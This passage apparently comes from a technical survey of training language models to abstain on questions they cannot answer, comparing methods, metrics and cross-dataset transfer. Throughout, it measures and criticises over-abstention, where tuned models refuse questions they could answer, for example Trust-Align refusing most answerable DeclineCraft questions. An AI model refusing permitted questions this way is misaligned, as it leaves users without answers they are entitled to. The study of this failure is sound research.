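*Purging the Gray Zone* also discards borderline questions, but finds them with a probe. An and colleagues first have the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the final-layer activation **x** whether the answer is right. The probe's boundary is the set of points where **w**·**x** + *b* = 0, and the distance of a question from it is

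*d* = |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖

The probe classifies the remaining training questions as known or unknown, and the quarter farthest from the boundary go into the fine-tuning set. Questions classified as known get their correct answer as the target, and those classified as unknown get "I don't know", whatever the model would have answered. Fine-tuning uses the standard cross-entropy loss.

An and colleagues tried this on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They scored known and unknown questions separately with F1, which combines the share of relevant questions a model handles correctly with the share of its answers or abstentions that are justified. These are the TriviaQA results when the probe reads the last token of the question.

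| Model and method | F1, answering known questions | F1, abstaining on unknown ones | Combined reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 77.3 | 71.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama3-8B, probe and distance filter | 80.9 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe and distance filter | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

Both sides improved on both models, which is more convincing than CRaFT's pattern, but the gains are small. On Qwen3-8B, the plain ten-sample filter described earlier had already reached 76.2. Reading the activation at the end of the model's answer instead gave 75.6, slightly worse than that filter.

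An and colleagues blame the "gray zone" near the boundary for most of the trouble in abstention training, but one of their own experiments suggests a weaker effect. They trained Qwen3-8B only on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, where the probe was not much better than chance, and got a reliability of 73.2, only 1.8 points below R-Tuning on an unfiltered sample.

### Choosing and weighting the examples

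Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, use gradients to choose examples. A gradient gives the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. One small training step on example *a*, with learning rate *η*, changes the loss on example *b* by about

Δ*L*(*b*) ≈ −*η* ∇*L*(*a*)·∇*L*(*b*)

so if the two gradients point the same way, training on one also helps with the other.

GRAIT labels a question unknown if its correctness is below 0.5, measured as in CRaFT. For each such question it computes **g**, the gradient of the loss with "I don't know" as the target. It also averages these gradients over all unknown questions, giving **u**, and over all known questions as if they too had "I don't know" as their target, giving **k**. The product **g**·**u** estimates how much an example teaches the model to abstain where it should, and GRAIT keeps the examples with the highest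 values. The product **g**·**k** estimates how much the same example teaches it to abstain where it shouldn't. Each example then gets a weight in the loss proportional to

exp[(**g**·**u** − **g**·**k**) / 0.05]

Suppose one example has products of 0.30 for unknown questions and 0.28 for known ones, and another has 0.25 and 0.15. The first pushes the model harder towards abstention, but almost as hard on known questions as on unknown ones. The differences are 0.02 and 0.10, so the second example counts about five times as much.

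The GRAIT paper compares GRAIT, R-Tuning and CRaFT by using each to train the same two Llama models with LoRA. It reports only the shares of right and wrong answers, so the table below estimates the abstention rate as the fall in wrong answers relative to the original model, and the over-abstention rate as the fall in right ones. These estimates assume that tuning changes whether a model answers but not what it answers.

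| In-domain test | R-Tuning: abstention / over-abstention (%) | CRaFT | GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 25 / 2 | 31 / 4 | 49 / 5 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 35 / 4 | 71 / 20 | 79 / 25 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B | 22 / 3 | 39 / 11 | 60 / 19 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 15 / 15 | 17 / 13 | 45 / 17 |

The assumption is weakest in the last row, because ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no abstention in the data, already cut Llama-3's right answers from 66.8% to 60.0%. In every row, GRAIT still has the highest selectivity, but it also over-abstains more than R-Tuning, although reducing over-abstention was one of its two aims.

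It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the gradients. GRAIT also selects the known questions that the model answers correctly most often. When the researchers picked known questions at random but changed nothing else, the Truthful Helpfulness Score for Llama-3 on MMLU fell from 36.4 to 20.0, about the same as R-Tuning's 20.4. Giving all the unknown examples equal weight lowered scores by only 0.1 to 1.4 points across the four tests. So selecting easy known questions, which needs no gradients, seems essential, and the weighting adds little.

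The gradients partly explain why over-abstention is so persistent. Across MMLU training examples, an example's push towards abstaining on unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its push towards abstaining on known ones. The examples that best teach a model to abstain on unknown questions therefore mostly teach it to abstain on known ones too.

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning changed the scores as much as any of these filters did. In the CRaFT paper, which used full fine-tuning, Llama-3 scored 18.8 on TriviaQA with correctness-only labels and 21.5 with CRaFT. In the GRAIT paper, which used LoRA, the corresponding scores were −0.5 and 2.0. With LoRA, the model kept more right answers but gave more than twice as many wrong ones, so results from papers with different training set-ups are not comparable.

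### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* starts from the opposite end, with ordinary instruction data, and looks for the examples that already affect abstention. Its training set is 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture. Nobody labels them by the model's accuracy. Instead, the researchers take 300 separate unanswerable questions and compute *f*, the average log-probability the model gives to an abstaining reply. They then estimate how *f* would change if an example *z* counted slightly more in training,

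*I*(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. This is close to GRAIT's product of gradients, with a correction for curvature.

Examples with high scores supposedly help abstention, and those with low scores supposedly harm it. One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. A low-scoring example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them at length.

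The researchers took 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the replies with abstentions, then retrained four models on the modified instruction data, each time starting from the same base model. Replacing the replies raised abstention in all four models, while deleting and upweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

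| Abstention rate on unanswerable questions (%) | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified data | 35 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Random examples rewritten | 39 | 48 | 47 | 50 |
| "Helpful" examples rewritten | 43 | 56 | 63 | 60 |
| "Harmful" examples rewritten | 49 | 63 | 49 | 63 |

One explanation is that deleting an example only removes its small effect on training, while rewriting it also trains the model in the opposite direction. The content of the target therefore seems to matter more than the example's weight, which is consistent with the small contribution of GRAIT's weighting.

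Targeted rewriting seems to have increased over-abstention substantially, although the study describes the increase as minor. Accuracy, here the share of all questions on which a model rightly answers or rightly abstains, changed by less than 1.5 points on every model. On OLMo2-7B, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 16 points while accuracy stayed at 70%, so the model must have lost about as many correct decisions on answerable questions as it gained on unanswerable ones. The reported scores imply that its over-abstention rate rose from about 11% to about 25%, while its selectivity rose by only about three points. Abstention did, however, increase most on the kinds of unanswerable question used to compute the influence scores.

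### Tokens with an adjustable threshold

The methods described so far fix a model's willingness to abstain during training. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) makes it adjustable afterwards. It adds special "refuse" and "respond" tokens to the vocabulary, and starts each training reply with the refuse token if the reply declines and the respond token if it doesn't. Fine-tuning uses the standard loss. At run time, the model emits the refuse token if that token's probability exceeds a threshold *T* chosen by the user, and the rest of the reply usually matches the token. If the probability is 0.3, the model declines at *T* = 0.1 and answers at *T* = 0.5.

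The labels come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, and do not depend on what the model knows. One of the dataset's five categories is safety refusals, and others cover questions with missing information or no determinate answer. CoCoNot also has contrast questions, which look similar but which the model should answer, so declining them is over-abstention.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on ordinary chat data mixed with about 10,000 of the requests that the model should decline. They did this both with and without about 1,000 contrast examples.

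| Training data and threshold | Declined, missing information (%) | Declined, no determinate answer (%) | Declined, contrast questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast examples, no token | 92.4 | 77.7 | 31.8 |
| Contrast examples, no token | 86.6 | 80.4 | 18.2 |
| Contrast examples and token | 90.7 | 85.8 | 13.3 |
| The same, with *T* = 0.1 | 95.0 | 88.5 | 22.8 |

When the data included contrast examples, the token both increased abstention and reduced over-abstention, even without a threshold. The contrast examples reduced over-abstention more than the token did. Without contrast examples, the token slightly increased over-abstention, from 31.8% to 32.9%. Lowering the threshold mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other.

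A version with a separate token for each category allows finer control. Setting *T* = 0.1 for only two categories raised the overall F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and left the contrast questions almost unaffected. But Jain and colleagues chose those thresholds on the evaluation questions, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. R-Tuning's probability of "sure" could also be compared with an adjustable threshold, but only after the model has produced an answer.

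Cohen and others (2024) add an "I don't know" token and change the training objective. As An and colleagues describe it, the loss moves probability towards this token when the model is uncertain, so the method uses no separate set of questions marked for refusal. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains an extra linear layer to output a confidence score instead of teaching the model to say it does not know. It uses LoRA to protect the model's original abilities.

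### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to say but not what to avoid, so Cheng and colleagues added preference training. Using their ten-sample labels, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on half of the labelled questions, then sampled its replies to the other half and built preference pairs from them. The pairs follow the pattern described earlier, with "I don't know" as the rejected reply on known questions, so training on them directly penalises over-abstention.

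Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimises

*L* = −ln *S*( *β* [ ln (π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln (π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] ) − *α* ln π(*y*⁺)

where *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before this stage, *S* is the logistic function, and *α* and *β* are constants. The first term widens the gap between the two replies. Cheng and colleagues added the last term, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply, because the model otherwise sometimes garbled its expression of ignorance.

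| TriviaQA, Llama-2-7b-chat | Abstention rate (%) | Right answers, as a share of all questions (%) | Right answers plus correct abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 54 | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84 | 28.6 | 74.8 |
| DPO | 70 | 39.3 | 77.9 |
| Best of ten replies | 74 | 38.4 | 79.0 |

After DPO, the model correctly abstained less often than after fine-tuning alone, but it gained more right answers than it lost correct abstentions, and it declined fewer known questions. In the last row, a separate reward model, trained on the same kind of pairs to score replies, picks the best of ten samples. This method has the highest total but needs ten replies to every question. Reinforcement learning against that reward model reached 76.5%, between fine-tuning and DPO.

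These totals depend on the mix of known and unknown questions in the test. The model trained with DPO answers more often, so it would make more errors on a test with more unknown questions, and supervised fine-tuning could do better overall.

### The methods compared

The results in the last column are in-domain and have different baselines, so they show what each method changed but can't be used to rank the methods.

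| Method | What counts as unknown | Target and objective | Models | In-domain change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty tuning (Yang and colleagues) | Share of right samples below a threshold, or each wrong sample | Apology, sometimes with stated confidence on known questions; fine-tuning | Llama-2 chat models | Higher honesty score than with prompting |
| Ten-sample labels (Cheng and colleagues) | Any of ten samples wrong | Fixed sentence of ignorance; fine-tuning | Llama-2-7b-chat | Abstention 54% → 84% against prompting; over-abstention 43% |
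| DPO on the same labels | As above | "I don't know" preferred to a wrong answer, right answer preferred to "I don't know" | Llama-2-7b-chat | Abstention 84% → 70% against fine-tuning; right answers 29% → 39% |
| CRaFT | Low correctness, low certainty, no improvement in rehearsal | "I don't know"; fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3, MMLU: abstention about 35% → 71%, over-abstention 4% → 20% |
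| GRAIT | Low correctness, then selection by gradient | "I don't know"; weighted fine-tuning | Same two | Llama-3, TriviaQA: abstention about 15% → 45%, over-abstention 15% → 17% |
| *Purging the Gray Zone* | Far on the unknown side of a probe's boundary | "I don't know"; fine-tuning | Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Qwen3: F1 on unknown questions 74.3 → 77.4, on known ones 75.8 → 77.7 |
| Influence-guided rewriting | No accuracy label; examples chosen by influence on abstention | Varied abstentions; fine-tuning | OLMo2-1B and 7B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B | OLMo2-7B: abstention 47% → 63%, over-abstention about 11% → 25% |
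| Refusal tokens (Jain and colleagues) | Dataset category, including safety refusals | Refuse token, then a reply that declines; fine-tuning and an adjustable threshold | Llama-3 8B | Missing information: abstention 87% → 91%; over-abstention on contrast questions 18% → 13% |

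## How can real transfer be told from a general rise in refusals?

If a model trained to abstain on general-knowledge questions also abstains more on chemistry questions it can't answer, it may have learned to recognize gaps in its knowledge, or it may just have become more reluctant to answer anything. To tell which, researchers must also test it on chemistry questions it can answer. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o abstained on 95.7% of the questions that called for it, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Its selectivity, the gap between those two rates, was therefore under 36 percentage points.

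### One test, several scores

Suppose a test in a new domain has 100 known questions, which the original model would get right if it had to answer everything, and 100 unknown questions, which it would get wrong. Two training methods turn this model into models C and D. Both would still get the same 100 questions right if they had to answer everything, and they differ only in when they abstain.

| | Original model | Model C | Model D |
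|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on 100 unknown questions | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Abstentions on 100 known questions | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| Right / wrong answers given | 90 / 70 | 50 / 30 | 88 / 40 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 56% | 62.5% | 69% |
| Selectivity (points) | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| *d′* | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| Refusal Index | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

C gave up 40 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, and its selectivity is unchanged, while D gave up 2 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. C still looks like the best of the three on the unknown questions alone, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rose from 56% to 62.5%. Accuracy rose only because the original model gave fewer wrong answers than right ones, so losing 40 of each removed a larger share of the wrong ones.

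Caution alone can produce the same effect in practice. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave five open models four system prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy on answered questions differed between the most and least cautious prompts by about half the average accuracy. This took no training, so any trained method should beat an instruction to answer only when certain. The AP score used for R-Tuning can mislead in a similar way, since it rises with accuracy.

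### Caution and discrimination

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how cautious a model is from how well it tells known questions from unknown ones. It assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that it doesn't know the answer, and that the model abstains when the evidence passes a threshold. Unknown questions produce more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. With *H* as the abstention rate and *F* as the over-abstention rate, they are

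*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the two distributions, measured in units of their spread. The criterion *c* gives the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the model abstains more readily. For the original model, *d′* = *z*(0.30) − *z*(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76. For C it is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. C's criterion has fallen from 0.90 to −0.26, so it is much more cautious and, if anything, worse at choosing when to abstain.

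Selectivity stays at 20 points even though *d′* falls, because a change of threshold alone can alter selectivity. If the original model's threshold shifted so that it abstained on half of the known questions, with *d′* still at 0.76, it would abstain on 78% of the unknown ones. Its selectivity would then be 28 points, and at the best possible threshold it would be about 30. C's selectivity is only 20 points. A gain of up to 10 points in selectivity therefore wouldn't show that the original model had become better at distinguishing known from unknown questions, but D's 48 points would require better discrimination.

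The formulas assume that both distributions are normal with equal spread, and *d′* is infinite if a model abstains on all or none of the questions in either group. With only 100 questions in each group, C's fall of 0.23 would be well within sampling error. *d′* can also shift when only caution changes. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompts meant to bias language models' judgments of texts mostly moved the criterion, but *d′* also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so small changes in *d′* are weak evidence for or against real transfer.

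### Comparing at the same abstention rate

A more direct approach is to make the original model abstain as often as the tuned one and compare the remaining answers. The simplest version withholds the original model's answers at random, and a more demanding one withholds those with the lowest confidence. The table shows both versions for the example, with *d′* assumed to stay at 0.76 in the "more cautious" rows.

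| | Abstentions, known | Abstentions, unknown | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 | 70 | 62.5% |
| Original, extra answers withheld at random | 55 | 65 | 56% |
| Original, more cautious | 46 | 74 | 68% |
| Model D | 12 | 60 | 69% |
| Original, extra answers withheld at random | 28 | 44 | 56% |
| Original, more cautious | 22 | 50 | 61% |

C beats random refusal but loses to a more cautious version of the model it came from. Beating random refusal is therefore an easy test, although a method that fails it has clearly failed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reduces the harder comparison to a single number. It counts the right answers a model would have given on the questions it declined, subtracts the number lost by declining the same number of lowest-confidence questions, and divides the difference by the number of abstentions. The result is (50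 − 46)/120, or about +3%, for C and (12 − 22)/72, or about −14%, for D. A positive value means that the model loses more right answers than it would by declining the lowest-confidence questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who found that R-Tuning did worse than semantic entropy, compared the two on coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. They give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Varying a model's confidence threshold across its full range produces a curve of risk against coverage, and a smaller area under the curve means a better trade-off. A model that has learned to abstain usually has only one point on this graph, so the fair comparison is between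 its risk and the original model's risk at the same coverage.

Even a lower risk at the same coverage could have another cause, because training may have improved the answers themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula,

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *G*_dis

Here *c* is the coverage, *r* the risk, and *r*₀ the original model's risk when it answers everything. *G*ₐₙₛ is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. C answers 40% of the questions, and 70 of its 120 abstentions avoid an error. Its risk is therefore *r* = 0.5/0.4 − 0 − 1.5 × 0.583 = 0.375, which matches its accuracy of 62.5%.

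They applied the formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Across Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions, TruthRL's average risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the original models when they used semantic entropy to abstain at the same rate. TruthRL's whole lead came from better answers rather than better abstention, since *G*_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the original models. When the researchers trained the models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide when to abstain, the average risk was 26.0%. These models were trained and tested on the same datasets, but better answers could also be mistaken for better abstention in a transfer test, since training on one set of facts may improve the answers to another.

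### Answerable twins

All these comparisons are valid only if the known and unknown questions are otherwise alike. If the unanswerable ones are shorter or stranger, a model can score well by refusing short or strange questions. The usual remedy is to pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that differs in one respect. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that SQuAD 2.0 and other well-known test sets lack such pairs, and makes its own unanswerable puzzles by deleting one example from a solvable puzzle.

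The way researchers make the twins matters. Kirichenko and colleagues copied math and science questions and removed all the context before the final question. The copies are much shorter than the originals, so a model could identify them by length without working out what was missing. Muhamed and colleagues guard against this kind of shortcut by making edits of three strengths. The mildest adds a little uncertainty that a competent model should resolve, so a model that abstains whenever a text looks odd will lose points. For one of their two benchmarks, they also started from 100 questions that every frontier model they tested had answered correctly, so a failure on an edited version comes from the edit.

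In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test AI agents that use software tools on 263 pairs of tasks. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first version of the task and declines the second, which calls for abstention. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved document, but in the second version the file and the registry disagree about which year's draft is the approved one. An agent that always refuses scores zero. One that refuses at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 25%. The best of the 17 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

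Paired scoring reduces the effect of general caution but doesn't remove it. Suppose the 200 questions in the example formed 100 pairs, and each model's decisions on the two halves of a pair were independent. The original model would pass 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the pairs and C would pass 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, although C is no better at telling the halves apart. Paired scores therefore also need to be compared at matched abstention rates.

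Answerable twins are also harder to make for questions about facts that a model happens to lack. A small edit can't make the question of where Hippolyte Le Bas died answerable for the model without changing the fact in question. The nearest substitute is a question on the same topic and in the same form that the model can answer, such as where a more famous French architect died.

### Labels after tuning and the Refusal Index

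Outdated labels are a problem for testing as well as training, so researchers need to recheck which questions the tuned model knows. Suppose that C, when made to answer everything, gets only 80 of the 100 known questions right, and that the 20 it has forgotten are all among the 50 it declined. By the new labels, it abstains on 30 of 80 known questions and 90 of 120 unknown ones. Its selectivity is then 37.5 points instead of 20, because the 20 abstentions on forgotten questions now count as justified rather than mistaken. A careful study would report results under both sets of labels, since the new ones are right for judging whether the model's abstention fits its current knowledge, but only the old ones show how many questions it answered correctly before training and no longer does.

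Pan and colleagues use the new labels in a measure they call the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong. It equals 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors. Estimating those probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so they use a two-pass test.

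1. The model goes through all the questions and may refuse. The share it refuses is *r*.
2. The model goes through the refused questions again with a prompt that forbids refusal. Combining these answers with those from the first pass gives *μ*, the share of all questions that it gets wrong.
3. Each question now falls into one of four groups: refused or answered, and right or wrong.

The calculation then treats refusal and error as the visible results of two hidden scores, *R* and *W*, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model refuses when *R* exceeds *τ*_R = *Φ*⁻¹(1 − *r*), and it is wrong when *W* exceeds *τ*_W = *Φ*⁻¹(1 − *μ*), where *Φ*⁻¹ is the same function as *z* above. A computer finds the *ρ* that makes the four observed counts most likely, that is, the one that maximizes

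Σ *n*ₖ ln *p*ₖ(*ρ*)

where *n*ₖ is the number of questions in group *k* and *p*ₖ(*ρ*) is the probability of that group. The index is then

Refusal Index = (6/*π*) arcsin(*ρ*/2)

In the worked example, half of all answers would be wrong, so *μ* = 0.5 and *τ*_W = 0. C refuses 60% of the questions, and 35% of all questions are ones it refuses and would have answered wrongly. These rates give a correlation of *ρ* = 0.32 and an index of 0.31. The original model has *ρ* = 0.44 and an index of 0.43, and D has *ρ* = 0.73 and an index of 0.71. Compared with the original model, the index is lower for C and higher for D, as is *d′*.

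A measure like this is useful only if it stays steady when a model merely becomes more cautious. Across the four prompts, the index's standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 39% for the refusal rate. The index was less steady for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. Across 16 models from 2025 and earlier, the index on SimpleQA ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had little to do with how often a model refused. For example, Qwen3-235B refused 36% of the questions and scored 0.33, while GLM-4.5 refused 79% and scored 0.30.

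The index has some drawbacks for testing transfer. It needs larger test sets than simpler scores do, and it can't be measured properly if a model keeps refusing on the second pass, which could easily happen after heavy abstention training. The second pass measures only the model's current knowledge, so the index doesn't penalize forgetting. The index also needs questions with right answers. To apply it to unanswerable questions, Pan and colleagues had to mix them with an equal number of answerable ones, so the result depends partly on which answerable ones they chose.

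### Abstention-tuned models on *DeclineCraft*

*DeclineCraft* (October 2026) reports enough data to check whether models fine-tuned to abstain refuse more in general. Its questions come from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, and the models can consult the wiki's pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions are about facts on those pages, while the 300 unanswerable ones are about later additions to the game (for example, how much protection copper horse armor gives). An LLM wrote both sets by the same procedure. With the names of game items removed, a simple classifier could barely tell the sets apart by their wording (AUROC 0.57).

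The benchmark includes three fine-tuned models, all based on Qwen2.5 from 2024. Trust-Align 3B and 7B learned through preference training to answer only from supplied documents. Abstain-R1 3B learned through reinforcement learning to abstain and state what information is missing. The over-abstention rates below are the shares of answerable questions that a model did not attempt. For the two models with neither tuning nor a special prompt, the rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy on all answerable questions to accuracy on those attempted.

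| Model | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Selectivity (points) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7 | 2 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 56 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 4 | 53 | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 57 | 32 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7 | 24 | 52 | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 27 | 61 | 1.8 |

Trust-Align 3B closely resembles the hypothetical model C. Its abstention rate rose by 54 points, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its selectivity did not change. The drop in Trust-Align 7B's selectivity mentioned earlier was about 20 points. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting but does not improve the trade-off itself.

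*DeclineCraft* also notes that its setting differs from the one each method was trained for. Trust-Align learned to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, but *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 learned without any documents. The results show how well the methods carry over to a new setting, and the methods may well do better at their original tasks. Still, the difference in rules can't explain most of Trust-Align's over-abstention. The search system supplied a passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed Trust-Align's rule perfectly should have declined only about 9% of them, but the 3B model declined 56%.

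Abstain-R1 fits the researchers' conclusion less well. Its prompt alone raised the abstention rate of the untuned 3B model from 35.7% to 75.7%. Selectivity also rose by about 18 points while *d′* fell slightly, which is what greater caution would produce. But compared with that same model and prompt, Abstain-R1 abstained on 12 points more of the unanswerable questions and attempted only 3 points fewer of the answerable ones. Caution can't explain a gain that large at nearly the same over-abstention rate. The researchers count it as movement along the trade-off because they compare it with a frontier of the best results from many models, not with its own starting point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the same abstention rate while attempting more questions.

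## Does abstention trained on one subject or dataset carry over to others?

Learned abstention usually carries over in part. On new subjects from the same dataset, models keep much of their ability to choose which questions to refuse. On new datasets, results range from good transfer to none, and changing the prompt can eliminate abstention. When transfer fails, some models refuse nearly everything and others stop refusing.

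### New subjects from the same dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on subjects they held out of training. For ParaRel, they trained on 5,575 questions and tested on 13,974 from the held-out domains. For MMLU, they trained on 2,448 questions from half the subjects and tested on 9,155 from the rest.

| Unseen subjects | Accuracy, ordinary tuning (%) | AP, ordinary tuning | AP, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
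| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 38.68 | 68.42 | 69.41 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 43.38 | 78.08 | 74.61 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 41.82 | 64.12 | 77.30 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 23.93 | 26.08 | 24.75 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 38.56 | 66.38 | 68.69 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 51.19 | 67.38 | 77.41 |

R-Tuning beat ordinary tuning in four of the six comparisons. Its largest lead, 13 points on ParaRel at 13B, came from a low score for ordinary tuning, as did its largest lead on the training subjects. From LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B, ordinary tuning's accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but its AP fell by 14. If its AP had stayed at 78, ordinary tuning would have scored slightly higher than R-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that ordinary tuning makes confidence less reliable and that R-Tuning protects against this. They may be right, but at 7B ordinary tuning had the higher AP on the same questions.

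The replacement variant, in which the model either answers or abstains, is easier to interpret. These rates are calculated the same way as those for the training subjects.

| Unseen subjects | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Selectivity (points) | Selectivity on training subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 69 | 37 | 32 | 68 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 84 | 49 | 36 | 65 |
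| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 86 | 40 | 46 | 67 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 98 | 97 | 0 | −1 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 89 | 82 | 8 | 7 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 65 | 37 | 29 | 25 |

On ParaRel, the models kept between about half and two thirds of their selectivity when tested on new subjects. Most of the loss came from over-abstention, which rose from 12–17% on the training subjects to 37–49% on the new ones. *d′* also fell, from about 2 to between 0.8 and 1.3, so the models were not only more cautious on new subjects but also worse at telling known questions from unknown ones. On MMLU, selectivity did not fall, but the two smaller models had almost none even on the training subjects.

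The ParaRel result may be due to the dataset's questions asking for a limited set of facts, such as a person's place of death or native language. A model can learn in training that it usually gets places of death wrong, which helps on new questions about places of death but much less on questions about other things.

R-Tuning-U, the version that sorts questions by the entropy of the model's answers, shows a similar decline. Zhang and colleagues used its probability of "sure" to rank another model's ParaRel answers. The ranking achieved 28% to 43% of the largest possible gain in AP over a random order on the training subjects but 10% to 16% on the new ones, so the stated confidence was still informative there, though much less so. R-Tuning-U's calibration error also roughly doubled or tripled on the new subjects, to between 0.05 and 0.13.

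### New datasets

Zhang and colleagues also trained on a mixture of ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA and two claim-checking datasets, WiCE and FEVER, then tested on HaluEval. R-Tuning had a higher AP than ordinary tuning at every model size: 73.9 against 72.1 at 3B, 77.2 against 76.2 at 7B, and 80.4 against 75.7 at 13B. These results are the main evidence for calling abstention a "meta-skill".

It is weak support, because HaluEval is unseen but fairly similar to the training data. Its questions come with a passage and often compare two people or things, like those in HotpotQA, where R-Tuning had its largest leads. Higher AP can also reflect better answers. Zhang and colleagues say that training on several tasks strengthens the skill, but they give no HaluEval score for a model trained on one task, so their results don't test that claim. They do show that some of the learned confidence carries over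 to a modestly different dataset.

CRaFT and GRAIT both test a similar change, training models on MMLU and evaluating them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The rates below come from the GRAIT experiments. Like the in-domain estimates, they rest on the assumption that tuning changes whether a model answers but not what it answers.

| Model and method | Abstention on ARC (%) | Over-abstention on ARC (%) | Selectivity on ARC (points) | Selectivity on MMLU |
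|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, R-Tuning | 17 | −4 | 21 | 23 |
| Llama-2-7B, CRaFT | 22 | −1 | 23 | 27 |
| Llama-2-7B, GRAIT | 42 | −2 | 45 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B, R-Tuning | 17 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3-8B, CRaFT | 35 | 8 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRAIT | 55 | 13 | 42 | 55 |

The negative rates mean that the tuned model gave more right answers than the original, so fine-tuning must have improved some answers.

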